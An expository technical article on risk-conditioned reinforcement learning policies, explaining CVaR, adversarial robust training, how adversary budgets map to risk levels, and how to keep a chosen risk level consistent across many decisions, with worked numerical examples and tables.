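# Risk-conditioned policies: choosing how cautious a trained system is at deployment

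## Why choose the degree of caution after training

A risk-conditioned policy is a trained decision rule with an extra numerical input that sets how much weight bad outcomes receive. An operator can change this number after training, so the same controller can drive faster on an empty road and more cautiously in heavy traffic. Developers more often choose the degree of caution before training and build it permanently into the policy. Risk-conditioned policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of driving, robot navigation, walking machines and finance, with some from tests on a few real robots and a 2026 study of language models.

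### Returns and how to rank them

In reinforcement learning, a system moves through a series of states. A state might consist of the positions and speeds of a car and the cars around it. In each state the system takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state, which usually depends partly on chance. The policy is the rule that determines which action the system takes in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the policy collects in one run, normally with later rewards discounted, so that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

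The same policy earns different returns in different runs because of chance, and the spread of those returns is its return distribution. Standard training optimizes only the average of that distribution. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the policy with the best average may still end in catastrophe on some runs, because an average weights outcomes by how likely they are.

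A more cautious way to rank policies starts from quantiles. The 0.1-quantile of a return distribution is the value below which a tenth of the runs fall. On its own it is a poor guide, because it is blind to how bad the runs in that tenth are. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over all of them. At risk level α it is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, which one can write as an average of quantiles:

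$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

where q(u) is the u-quantile. At α = 1 this is the plain average. As α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return, so smaller values of α mean more caution.

Suppose policy A returns 10 in nine runs out of ten and −50 in the tenth, while policy B returns 3 every time. A's average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than B's. For any α of at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of A's runs contains all the bad runs, plus enough good runs to fill the remaining α − 0.1. A's CVaR is then (0.1 × (−50) + (α − 0.1) × 10) / α, which simplifies to 10 − 6/α. B's CVaR is 3 at every level. The two are equal at α = 6/7, or about 0.86, and B has the higher CVaR at every lower α.

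| Risk level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 4 | 3 | A |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | −2 | 3 | B |
| 0.2 | −20 | 3 | B |
| 0.1 or less | −50 | 3 | B |

Someone who will run the policy ten thousand times and can absorb each loss should take A, while someone who will run it once and cannot survive a −50 should take B. They agree on every fact about the two policies and differ only in the α they choose.

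Papers often define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This is correct for a smooth distribution, but A's distribution has only two values. At α = 0.2 its quantile is 10, so every run lies at or below the quantile and this definition gives 4, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, worked out the version that holds for distributions with jumps. It counts only as many of the runs exactly at the quantile as are needed to fill the fraction α, which gives the −20 in the table.

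### Training against an adversary

An older way to make a policy cautious uses an adversary instead of a risk level. In minimax training, which comes from robust control theory, the designer trains a policy to perform as well as possible under the worst disturbance the adversary is allowed to apply. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to deep neural networks to address the failure of simulator-trained policies on real machines, which happens because the simulator gets friction, masses and much else slightly wrong. The paper proposed treating all such errors as extra forces on the machine and training a second network to learn where and when those forces do the most damage.

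The method trains two policies, a protagonist and an adversary. The protagonist tries to perform the task, such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. The adversary can push on the robot at points chosen beforehand, in this case the foot, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The algorithm updates the protagonist for some iterations with the adversary frozen, then updates the adversary with the protagonist frozen, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to cope with only that one pattern of pushes.

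How cautious the trained policy is depends on the limit on the adversary's strength, called the adversary budget. Pinto and colleagues note that this limit, which in their case is on force, plays the same role as α in CVaR. A stronger adversary shifts training towards worse runs, and an adversary of zero strength gives ordinary training. For CVaR the link is exact, since each risk level is equivalent to an adversary that can change the probabilities of events up to a limit.

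The adversary's budget can also be measured in other units. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, the adversary, sometimes called "Nature", chooses the probabilities of moving from state to state from an "uncertainty set", such as all those within a distance ε of the estimates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary that falsifies what the policy observes, shifting each component of the observation by at most ε at every step.

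In early tests, adversarial training made policies more robust with little or no loss of ordinary performance. Without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 for the standard method on a simulated running cheetah, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a two-legged walker. It tied on a pendulum and scored about 1% lower on a swimmer and a hopper. It also held up better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction. But they warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from doing the task. Nine years later, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, still describe this as the central difficulty. An unregulated adversary can always make the controller perform worse by pushing harder, and training against it often leaves the policy with much worse ordinary performance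 than one with no robustness training.

### What too much caution looks like

An over-conservative policy gives up more ordinary performance than the actual danger justifies, and in the extreme it doesn't attempt the task at all. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) shows this extreme in a toy grid world with one rewarding goal square and several fatal ones. An agent using ordinary planning walks to the goal, but one that plans against an adversary with a rather large budget for altering the agent's movements stays off the path altogether, because every route to the goal passes somewhere that a strong enough push could be fatal.

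The same logic applies to the two-policy example if we replace B with a policy that does nothing and always returns 0. A's CVaR is negative when α is below 0.6, so at those levels doing nothing ranks higher than A, even though A succeeds nine times in ten.

Something close to this happened in a driving simulation. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a single network to control a car's acceleration, with α as an extra input. The reward was −50 for a collision, 0 for failing to complete a manoeuvre, and a positive amount that grew with speed for completing it. At α = 0.02, the car merged onto a highway in every trial under the traffic conditions it was trained in. When they made the other cars faster or more numerous, it crashed in at most 1% of trials but completed the merge in only 1% to 7%. In the same tests, the network merged successfully in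 70% to 94% of trials at α = 0.6, with collisions in at most 2%. At α = 1, collisions rose to between 8% and 18%.

A setting of 0.02 was therefore very poor for the merge. For an unprotected left turn, the other manoeuvre in the study, it produced no collisions and 100% success in every altered test, whereas α = 1 led to collisions in 15% to 26% of trials. A designer who had to fix one level for both manoeuvres would have had to accept worse results on one of them. Tests under training conditions would not have revealed this problem, because 0.02 looked flawless on both manoeuvres there.

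### Why a level fixed before training is often wrong

As in the driving result, the right amount of caution generally depends on where the policy will run, which the designer often does not know at training time. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for simulated hopping robots with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 units. Each policy was unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the robot fell over when it tried to move forward.

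Their remedy is also the best case for fixing the level of caution in advance. They trained a single policy over a range of masses and optimised it for the worst tenth of them, which amounts to fixing CVaR's α at 0.1 before training. That policy hopped well across all the masses tested, with almost no loss of performance at any of them. A fixed level can therefore be good enough, but it worked here for two reasons that did not apply to the highway merge: the designers could write down the range of masses beforehand, and a hopping gait that suits many masses evidently loses little performance at any one of them.

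Conditions also differ between the settings where a single policy is deployed. Language models are the clearest example. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that no single risk level is likely to suit all applications and users. Even a small chance of a severely harmful answer may be unacceptable in medical advice, but the same strictness in creative writing makes the model less helpful and its output less varied, for little gain. Individual users may also want different trade-offs.

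Developers of robust policies usually search for a good degree of caution before release. *LiRA* (2024), a method for training robots against a "light" adversary, sets the maximum disturbance in advance. Andam and colleagues report that the weight between ordinary performance and robustness is among the most important settings in robust training, and that existing methods typically try several values, pick one and hold it constant. Their own method adjusts the weight automatically during training, which removes the search, but the finished policy still has only one trade-off. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) trains policies at several levels of risk aversion, then looks for the training level that gives the best guaranteed performance under each deployment condition. It advises choosing the level to suit the expected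 deployment, which is sound but assumes that someone can anticipate the deployment.

Even a correct forecast can go out of date within minutes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* about vehicles that face wind, water currents and hidden obstacles. The danger changes as the vehicle moves, and so does the appropriate level of caution. A boat that needs α = 0.1 beside a whirlpool wastes time and fuel by keeping that setting in open water.

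### Three ways to match caution to conditions

An operator who wants to adjust a system's caution to the conditions can train one risk-conditioned policy and set how cautious it is during use. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) built such a policy for navigation. They stress the practical benefit of being able to change the risk measure at run time without retraining or fine-tuning.

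The operator can instead keep a library of specialists, each trained for a single risk level or adversary budget, and switch between them. Each specialist can use its full capacity for one setting, but the library covers only the settings chosen for training, and each one requires another training run and another stored model. Liu and colleagues consider repeated training and storage a serious burden for language models. For a small controller, storage hardly matters, though the training runs would still add up. The driving policy of Tang and colleagues had three hidden layers of 32 units each, so a hundred copies would fit on any ordinary computer.

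Alternatively, the operator can wait until the conditions are known and retrain a minimax policy with a budget that suits them. This avoids guessing, and the adversary can be modeled on the real disturbance. But retraining requires a simulator, computing time and new testing whenever the budget changes, and it cannot respond to events during a run.

Researchers disagree about whether a single policy, though more convenient, performs worse than separate ones. Liu and colleagues found that their single policy closely matched policies trained for individual risk levels. Godbout and Durand constructed a decision problem in which no single policy of one common theoretical type can be optimal from every starting risk level, and they advise practitioners to train separate policies for the risk profiles they care about. Their proof shows that a loss can exist, but not how large it is on the tasks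 people actually train for.

Either a person or the system itself can set the caution level α. A person can choose it once, before a deployment or a run, based on how bad a failure would be. For example, a hospital and a fiction-writing service could run the same language model at different settings. Alternatively, the system can adapt α while it operates. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier navigation systems that do this, some by becoming more cautious as obstacles get closer, others by monitoring the lower tail of their own predicted returns.

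A level of caution that a person sets and leaves alone cannot follow changes in the danger. If the system adapts the level itself, it needs a rule that turns some measurement into a value of α, and the rule can be no better than the measurement. Zhang and colleagues stress that two situations can look nearly identical to a vehicle's sensors but have very different currents. A vehicle that sets its caution by the distance to visible obstacles will lower its caution when no obstacle is near, even if the currents are dangerous.

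## Translating an adversary's budget into a risk level

An adversary's budget converts exactly into a risk level when the adversary can only change how likely each outcome is, not apply forces or falsify observations. If its budget lets it make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely as before, the lowest average return it can cause is the policy's CVaR at level α.

### The dual form of CVaR

Write Z for the return and ξ for the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. Then

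$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le \xi\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

Mathematicians call this the dual form of CVaR. The condition E[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The two sides agree because the adversary's best strategy is to put all the probability on the worst fraction α of runs. It multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by the full 1/α, then that of the next worst, and so on, until it has raised outcomes that originally had a combined probability of α. Their new probabilities sum to α × 1/α = 1, which leaves zero for every other outcome. The average under the new probabilities is therefore the average over those worst runs.

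Policy A from the earlier example returns −50 in one run out of ten and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the adversary can double any probability, so it raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of the good outcome to 0.8. The average return becomes 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 10 = −2, which matches the formula 10 − 6/α. At α = 0.1 the bad outcome becomes certain, so a larger budget has no further effect.

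Godbout and Durand call 1/α a "perturbation budget". This interpretation makes CVaR useful even to someone who cares only about average return but distrusts the simulator. If no outcome is more than twice as likely in reality as in simulation, the policy's real average return is at least its simulated CVaR at α = 0.5.

### Spreading the budget over a whole run

A run consists of many steps, and chance enters at each of them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let the adversary multiply the probabilities of the possible next states at every step. They limited the product of these factors along the run:

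$$\delta_1\cdot\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta\quad\text{for every possible run}$$

They proved that the worst average result under this limit is the CVaR of the total at α = 1/η. A run's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so the step factors together multiply it by δ₁δ₂⋯δ_T. The adversary therefore reweights whole runs by at most η, and the one-step result applies. Conversely, it can break any permitted reweighting of runs into step factors, as long as its choice at each step may depend on the entire run so far.

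Limiting the product forces the adversary to ration its interference. With η = 25, it can make one bad event 25 times as likely, or each of two bad events five times as likely. If it interferes equally at 40 steps, it can raise the probability of a bad event by only about 8% each time. In standard robust control, the limit renews at every step, so the adversary can use all of it every time. A limit of 25 per step is therefore far harsher than α = 0.04, and Chow and colleagues regard the standard approach as very conservative. *RASR* (2022) cautions that training for CVaR over whole runs does not readily reduce to a standard robust problem.

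Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A simulated vehicle received a penalty of 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, and it slipped in a random direction 5% of the time. They used the original map to compute a policy at α = 1 and a more cautious one at α = 0.11, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. Over 400 runs on the altered maps, the α = 1 policy failed more than 120 times and the α = 0.11 policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average total penalty was only 4% higher.

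This is a large gain for a small loss, but the theorem does not explain all of it. Moving an obstacle makes a safe cell fatal, which no change in the probability of slipping can do. The cautious policy had learned to keep its distance from obstacles because it could slip, and that distance also happened to protect it from errors in the map.

The paper also offered an algorithm for finding the best policy at every risk level at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, gave a small counterexample in which the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. The algorithm in effect lets the policy choose its actions after the adversary has allocated its budget, whereas a real policy must be fixed first. The equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary still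 holds, because it concerns a policy that is already fixed.

### ACReL: a learned adversary with a budget

The adversary of Chow and colleagues is a device for interpreting CVaR. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, turned it into a second neural network that trains alongside the policy. The name stands for Adversarial CVaR Reinforcement Learning. Each run starts with a budget η, and each step goes as follows:

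1. The agent observes its state and chooses an action.
2. The adversary observes the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget. It multiplies each probability by a factor no larger than that budget, keeping the total at 1.
3. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities. The agent receives the reward and the adversary receives its negative.
4. The simulator divides the remaining budget by the factor that the adversary had applied to the state that actually came up.

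Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has a 0.1 chance of slipping. The adversary raises this chance to 0.5, a factor of 5, which lowers the chance of not slipping from 0.9 to 0.5, a factor of 5/9. If the agent slips, the remaining budget is 25/5 = 5. If it doesn't, the budget grows to 25/(5/9) = 45. In both cases, the product of the factors over the whole run can still reach 25 but not exceed it.

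Both players optimise an ordinary average, so standard training methods work for each. At equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its own behaviour, the policy has the best possible CVaR at α = 1/η. By the earlier equivalence, a policy's average against its worst adversary is its CVaR, so if that average is g below the equilibrium value, the policy's CVaR is also g below the best possible.

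Getting near equilibrium is the hard part. Godbout and colleagues prove convergence only when rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, and they concede that convexity is restrictive. Their proof also assumes networks expressive enough to represent both ideal players, and a simulator whose transition probabilities the trainer can read and change.

Their experiment used a small grid with a patch of lava near both the start and the goal. The agent lost 0.035 per step, gained 1 at the goal and lost 1 in the lava, and each run lasted at most 40 steps. The simulator replaced the agent's move with a random one 10% of the time. Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 corresponded to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. If the random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, an agent beside the lava has a 0.025 chance of slipping in. An adversary with a budget of 25 can raise that chance to 0.625, and one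 with a budget of 100 can raise it to 1.

ACReL's policies took wider routes around the lava as α fell, as the theory suggests. The policies of IQN-CVaR, an established method that learns the quantiles of the return and optimises CVaR directly, did the same. Both methods were slightly overcautious at α = 1 and α = 0.01, but ACReL came closer than IQN-CVaR to the reference route at α = 0.04. The methods differed more in reliability, which the table shows as the number of training runs, out of ten, that failed to converge.

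| Method and training length | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a failed run, the agent walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out. No risk level favours this, not even an extremely cautious one, because waiting out the 40 steps returns −1.4, while walking straight into the lava returns −1.07. Godbout and colleagues suspect that these agents rarely came across the goal during training and so never learned to head for it.

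The adversary learned to spend its budget sensibly. It interfered mostly at the start of the route, next to the lava. With a larger budget, it also made slips *less* likely than normal while the agent was in the safe middle of the route, which rebuilt its budget for an attack near the goal.

These results are modest evidence for the method. The task was a single toy grid, and the networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. The reference routes came from the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, which Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. The adversary altered the probabilities of the four moves because early attempts to have it alter the probabilities of all possible next states had failed. On a grid the two are nearly the same, but those failures suggest the method may work poorly in systems with many possible next states.

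A later method avoids step-by-step interference. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a diffusion model, which builds a whole run at once by gradually removing noise, and steered it towards runs with low returns. The policy then trained on these bad runs. On simulated robots whose physics differed from training, these policies were more robust than those of existing methods. The steering weights each run by a factor that falls exponentially as its return rises, a smooth substitute for CVaR's sharp cut-off. Foffano and colleagues discuss how to tune this factor so that the weights stay within 1/α.

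### Where the conversion fails

Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so if a driving simulator never produces ice, no value of α, however small, prepares the policy for ice. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with entropic value-at-risk, a close relative of CVaR. When they gave a disaster zero probability and increased its loss from 50 to 1,000, the risk measure did not change. CVaR would not change either, for the same reason.

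To fix this, they use a different adversary, which uses up its budget according to how far it moves probability from one outcome to another. It can give probability to outcomes the simulator never produced, if they are close enough to ones it did produce. With this adversary, the same increase in the loss changed the measured risk by 807.5. The designer now has to define a distance between any two outcomes, which is easy for positions on a map but much harder for, say, types of equipment failure.

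Varying the training conditions also helps. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopping robot at α = 0.1 while varying friction, joint damping and inertia but keeping the torso mass fixed. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. Some protection carries over to conditions that training left out, but the theory does not predict how much. The danger that α = 0.1 represents also depends on how widely the conditions vary, because the worst tenth of a narrow range of friction values is much milder than the worst tenth of a wide one.

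A bound ε on observation errors, or a cap on the force an adversary may apply, does not correspond to a fixed α. Suppose falsified observations of size ε raise policy A's chance of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.25. Its average return falls to −5, which equals its CVaR at α = 0.4 without falsified observations. This conversion holds only for A, because the same ε might barely affect a policy that keeps well clear of danger. Policy B always returns 3, so its CVaR is 3 at every α. A falsified observation could still make B crash, and no α would give the resulting lower return.

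Godbout and colleagues differ here from Pinto and colleagues, who likened the limit on force in their adversarial training to α. Godbout and colleagues call that link informal because nobody can translate a range of forces into a particular risk level.

Training for CVaR can nevertheless help against such disturbances. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) kept a policy's CVaR within a limit during training, then added random noise to its observations in testing. The policy did markedly better than the alternatives on a simulated swimmer and hopper, and it also held up better under deliberate attacks. Performance fell as the noise grew, by an amount that depended on the policy's value function range, which is the difference in expected return between good and bad states. Two of the comparison methods lost little because their range was small.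 A developer cannot determine this range from α in advance because it is a property of the finished policy.

Even among adversaries that only change probabilities, the form of the limit on those changes determines the corresponding risk measure. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the general result that every coherent risk measure, meaning one that meets a few standard consistency conditions, equals the worst average over its own set of probability distributions. CVaR corresponds to the set defined by a cap on the factor that multiplies each probability.

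A common alternative is to limit relative entropy, which is the average, under the altered distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which the adversary has changed each probability. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a limit of −ln α on relative entropy gives entropic value-at-risk at level α, which is always at least as cautious as CVaR at the same level. The CVaR adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/α, so the average logarithm of its factors is at most −ln α. The entropy-limited adversary can therefore make every change the CVaR adversary can, as well as others.

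The gap can be large. For policy A at α = 0.5, the relative-entropy limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, which lets the adversary raise the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to about 0.58 and bring the average down to about −25. CVaR at the same α is −2, and it reaches −25 only when α is about 0.17. Two teams that both report "α = 0.5" may therefore mean very different amounts of caution.

A designer can also penalize the adversary for relative entropy instead of capping it. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) shows that this matches the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βZ)], where a larger β means more caution. *RASR* notes that this parameter is hard to interpret and hard to compare with a CVaR level.

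| What limits the adversary | Matching risk measure |
|---|---|
| No run becomes more than 1/α times as likely | CVaR at level α |
| Relative entropy of at most −ln α | Entropic value-at-risk at level α |
| A charge for relative entropy | Entropic risk measure |
| Distance over which it moves probability | The measure of Ganguly and Křetínský |
| Size of observation errors, or maximum force | None that holds for all policies |

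### Finding the right level by experiment

When no formula converts a budget into a risk level, a developer can measure the relationship for their own system. The developer first chooses a set of risk levels, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Roughly even ratios between levels make sense because the adversary's factor is 1/α, and Chow and colleagues spaced the levels in their algorithm similarly. The developer then chooses several disturbance budgets, including zero, in the units that matter for deployment, such as newtons of force or centimetres of sensor error.

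The developer then attacks the policy at every combination of risk level and budget and records the average return and the number of failures. The score can be a plain average because the attack already supplies the bad conditions. Each level needs its own attack, because one tuned against the policy at α = 1 may miss the weaknesses of the policy at α = 0.1 and so overstate the benefit of caution. Six levels and five budgets require 30 attacks.

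Rajeswaran and colleagues ran part of such a sweep, varying the simulated robot's physical properties instead of using an active attacker. They trained a policy at each of several levels of α, with 200 rounds of 240 simulated runs. The first 100 rounds used α = 1 because starting at a low level had made training unstable. Lower levels gave more consistent returns but a slightly lower average. At α = 0.05, the average return was 2,889 and the median 2,939, but one run in twenty still returned 1,662 or less.

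A full sweep produces a table of the best level for each budget. The table applies only to that policy, simulator and kind of disturbance, so one made for sensor errors can't be used for gusts of wind. Even at the largest budget, the best level may not be the lowest one tested. In the highway merge described earlier, α = 0.02 kept the car out of collisions in changed traffic mainly by stopping it from merging. If the policy does badly at every level once the budget passes some point, the disturbance is probably creating situations that training never produced, and the developer should add them to the training conditions before trying a lower α.

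## Keeping a risk level meaningful over many decisions

An operator who sets α = 0.1 usually wants the worst tenth of runs to go as well as possible. A policy that reapplies α = 0.1 at every decision optimizes a different objective, and over a long run it can be far more cautious than the operator intended. Most deep learning methods use a third procedure, which may optimize neither objective. The known remedy is to give the policy the return still needed as an additional input.

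### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR applies the risk level once, to the total return of the run. Nested CVaR, which some papers call dynamic CVaR, applies it at every step. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. It takes the CVaR of the last reward, treats that number as the value of reaching the last state, and then does the same one step earlier:

$$D(s)=\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma D(s')\,\big]$$

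where s is the current state, r the next reward and s′ the next state.

Suppose a run has ten steps, each with an even chance of earning 1 or 0. The average return is 5, and the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is about 3.8. The nested CVaR at the same level is 0, because the worst half of the last step's outcomes earns 0, so that step adds nothing to the nested CVaR, and the same is then true of each earlier step. Nested CVaR would rank this policy below one that earned 0.1 for certain.

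Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget at every step, as standard robust control does. At α = 0.5, the adversary can make a ten-step path 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Ten failures in a row, otherwise a one-in-1,024 event, then become certain. A static adversary would need α of about 0.001 to do the same. Nested CVaR therefore makes the policy over-conservative again, even at an α that looks moderate.

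Nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a run has an even chance of taking either of two branches. One always returns 5, and the other returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the second branch has a CVaR of 6, so the first branch is the worse half and the nested CVaR is 5. But the worst half of all runs consists of the 10% that return 0 and the 40% that return 5, so the static CVaR is only 4. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) construct an example of each kind of error and add that nested CVaR is hard to interpret.

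The advantage of nested CVaR is consistency over time. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best policy for nested CVaR depends only on the current state, while the best policy for static CVaR may also depend on what has happened so far.

### A policy that reverses its own plan

Consider a run with two steps. The first earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. The policy sees the result and then chooses between a certain 3 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. It has four possible plans:

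| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 5 | Possible returns | Static CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 3 | Certain 3 | 3, 8 | 3 |
| Certain 3 | Gamble | 3, 5, 15 | 3 |
| Gamble | Certain 3 | 0, 8, 10 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2.5 |

The best plan at α = 0.5 is to gamble after a first reward of 0 and take the certain 3 after a 5. But if the first reward is 0 and the policy applies α = 0.5 again to the remaining return, it takes the certain 3 instead, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes gives 0. A policy that does this in every run has a static CVaR of 3 instead of 4.

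The plan made sense because the runs with a bad start make up the entire worst half if the policy always takes the certain 3. Gambling lifts half of them to 10, and runs that return 8 replace those in the worst half. The later reversal is known as time inconsistency. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who took over after the first step and cared only about what came next could reasonably prefer the 3. But it does not serve an operator who chose α for the whole run.

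Lim and Malik found the same conflict in a task with three consecutive decisions. Each decision is between a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Judged over the whole run, always choosing the riskier reward is better than always choosing the safer one once α exceeds about 0.625. A policy that evaluates only the last decision switches to the riskier reward at about 0.83. Between those levels it is too cautious, because it doesn't account for independent variations partly canceling over three steps.

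### What most deep methods do instead

Deep methods for risk-sensitive control commonly use a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole return distribution of each action. At every step, they choose the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR. They use the same rule to choose the next state's action when training the critic. Unlike nested CVaR, this approach passes the full distribution back from step to step and uses CVaR only to choose between actions.

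Lim and Malik prove that this procedure can miss both the static and the nested optimum. Their argument uses two small games, which can be illustrated with numbers. In the first, the player has a 60% chance of winning 1 and, after a failure, gets one more try at the same odds. The player therefore wins nothing 16% of the time. Before starting, the player may take a guaranteed 0.05 instead. At α = 0.25, the game's static CVaR is 0.36, but its nested CVaR is 0 because each try fails more than a quarter of the time. Nested CVaR therefore favours the guaranteed 0.05, while the usual deep method chooses to play because it uses the full distribution of outcomes.

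In the second game, the offer of 0.05 comes only after the first try has failed. The remaining try has a 40% chance of failure and a CVaR of 0, so the deep method takes the 0.05. This gives it a static CVaR of 0.05 over whole runs, whereas trying again would give 0.36. The method therefore misses the static optimum in this game, having missed the nested optimum in the first.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25, Lim and Malik found that the usual procedure did worse than risk-neutral training, both on average and on the CVaR it was meant to improve. That result comes from three training runs of 30 million steps, and they caution that longer training might change it. They also trained policies to decide when to exercise stock options. On prices from 2016 to 2019, their method did better than the usual one at various risk levels, with the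 largest gains at low α.

By contrast, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) deliberately used the usual procedure in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. They acknowledge that the best policy depends on rewards already received, but report that policies based only on the current state typically still reached a high CVaR. Their tests included simulated treatment of diabetes and HIV.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

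One apparent solution is to give the policy a risk level that changes with events, as Chow and colleagues' algorithm does. When the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by some factor, the algorithm multiplies the risk level by the same factor.

Hau and colleagues found a counterexample to this algorithm that starts in either of two states with equal probability. In the first, the policy chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The second state always returns 10. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is 0 if the policy chooses the certain return and −14 if it gambles, but the algorithm computes a value of 4.

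No real policy achieves this value of 4. The adversary would put all the probability on the first state if the policy chose the certain 0, which would bring the average down to 0, and would use a different allocation if the policy chose the gamble. The algorithm arrives at 4 because it lets the policy act second, which forces the adversary to compromise between the two allocations.

Godbout and Durand's impossibility result uses a version of this problem with a third action. Runs that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running level of 0.5. Each run needs a different action there, but a policy whose only inputs are the state and the running level cannot distinguish them.

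### Tracking the return still needed

Bäuerle and Ott published a remedy in 2011 that avoids this problem. It uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\ \Big\{\,b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Z is the return and b is a threshold. The expectation is the average shortfall below b, with runs above b counting as zero. The α-quantile of Z is always an optimal choice of b.

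Once b is fixed, the policy only has to minimise the average shortfall. This is an ordinary average, so ordinary step-by-step methods can handle it if the policy knows how much return it still needs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a starting threshold b.
2. At each step, let the policy see both the state and the current b.
3. After a reward r, replace b with (b − r)/γ. Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later rewards.
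4. At the end of the run, penalise the policy by whatever part of b remains unmet.
5. Compare starting thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest value in the formula.

In the two-step example, with no discounting, let b be the reward still needed to reach the threshold after the first step. For b between 3 and 10, the certain 3 leaves a shortfall of b − 3 and the gamble leaves b/2 on average, so the gamble is better when b is above 6. At α = 0.5 the best starting threshold is 8. After a first reward of 0, b is 8 and the policy gambles. After a 5, b is 3 and it takes the certain 3. This is the best plan, and the policy now carries it out without reversing it. A quarter of all runs fall short by 8, so the average shortfall is 2 and the CVaR is 8 − 2/0.5 = 4.

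The rule "gamble if you need more than 6" does not mention α. The risk level enters the formula only as the weight on the average shortfall, after the policy has already made that shortfall as small as possible for a given threshold. If one solves the problem for all thresholds, the same solution serves every risk level, and only the starting threshold changes:

| α | Starting threshold | After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 5 | Static CVaR |
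|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Gamble | Gamble | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | Gamble | Certain 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | Certain 3 | Either | 3 |

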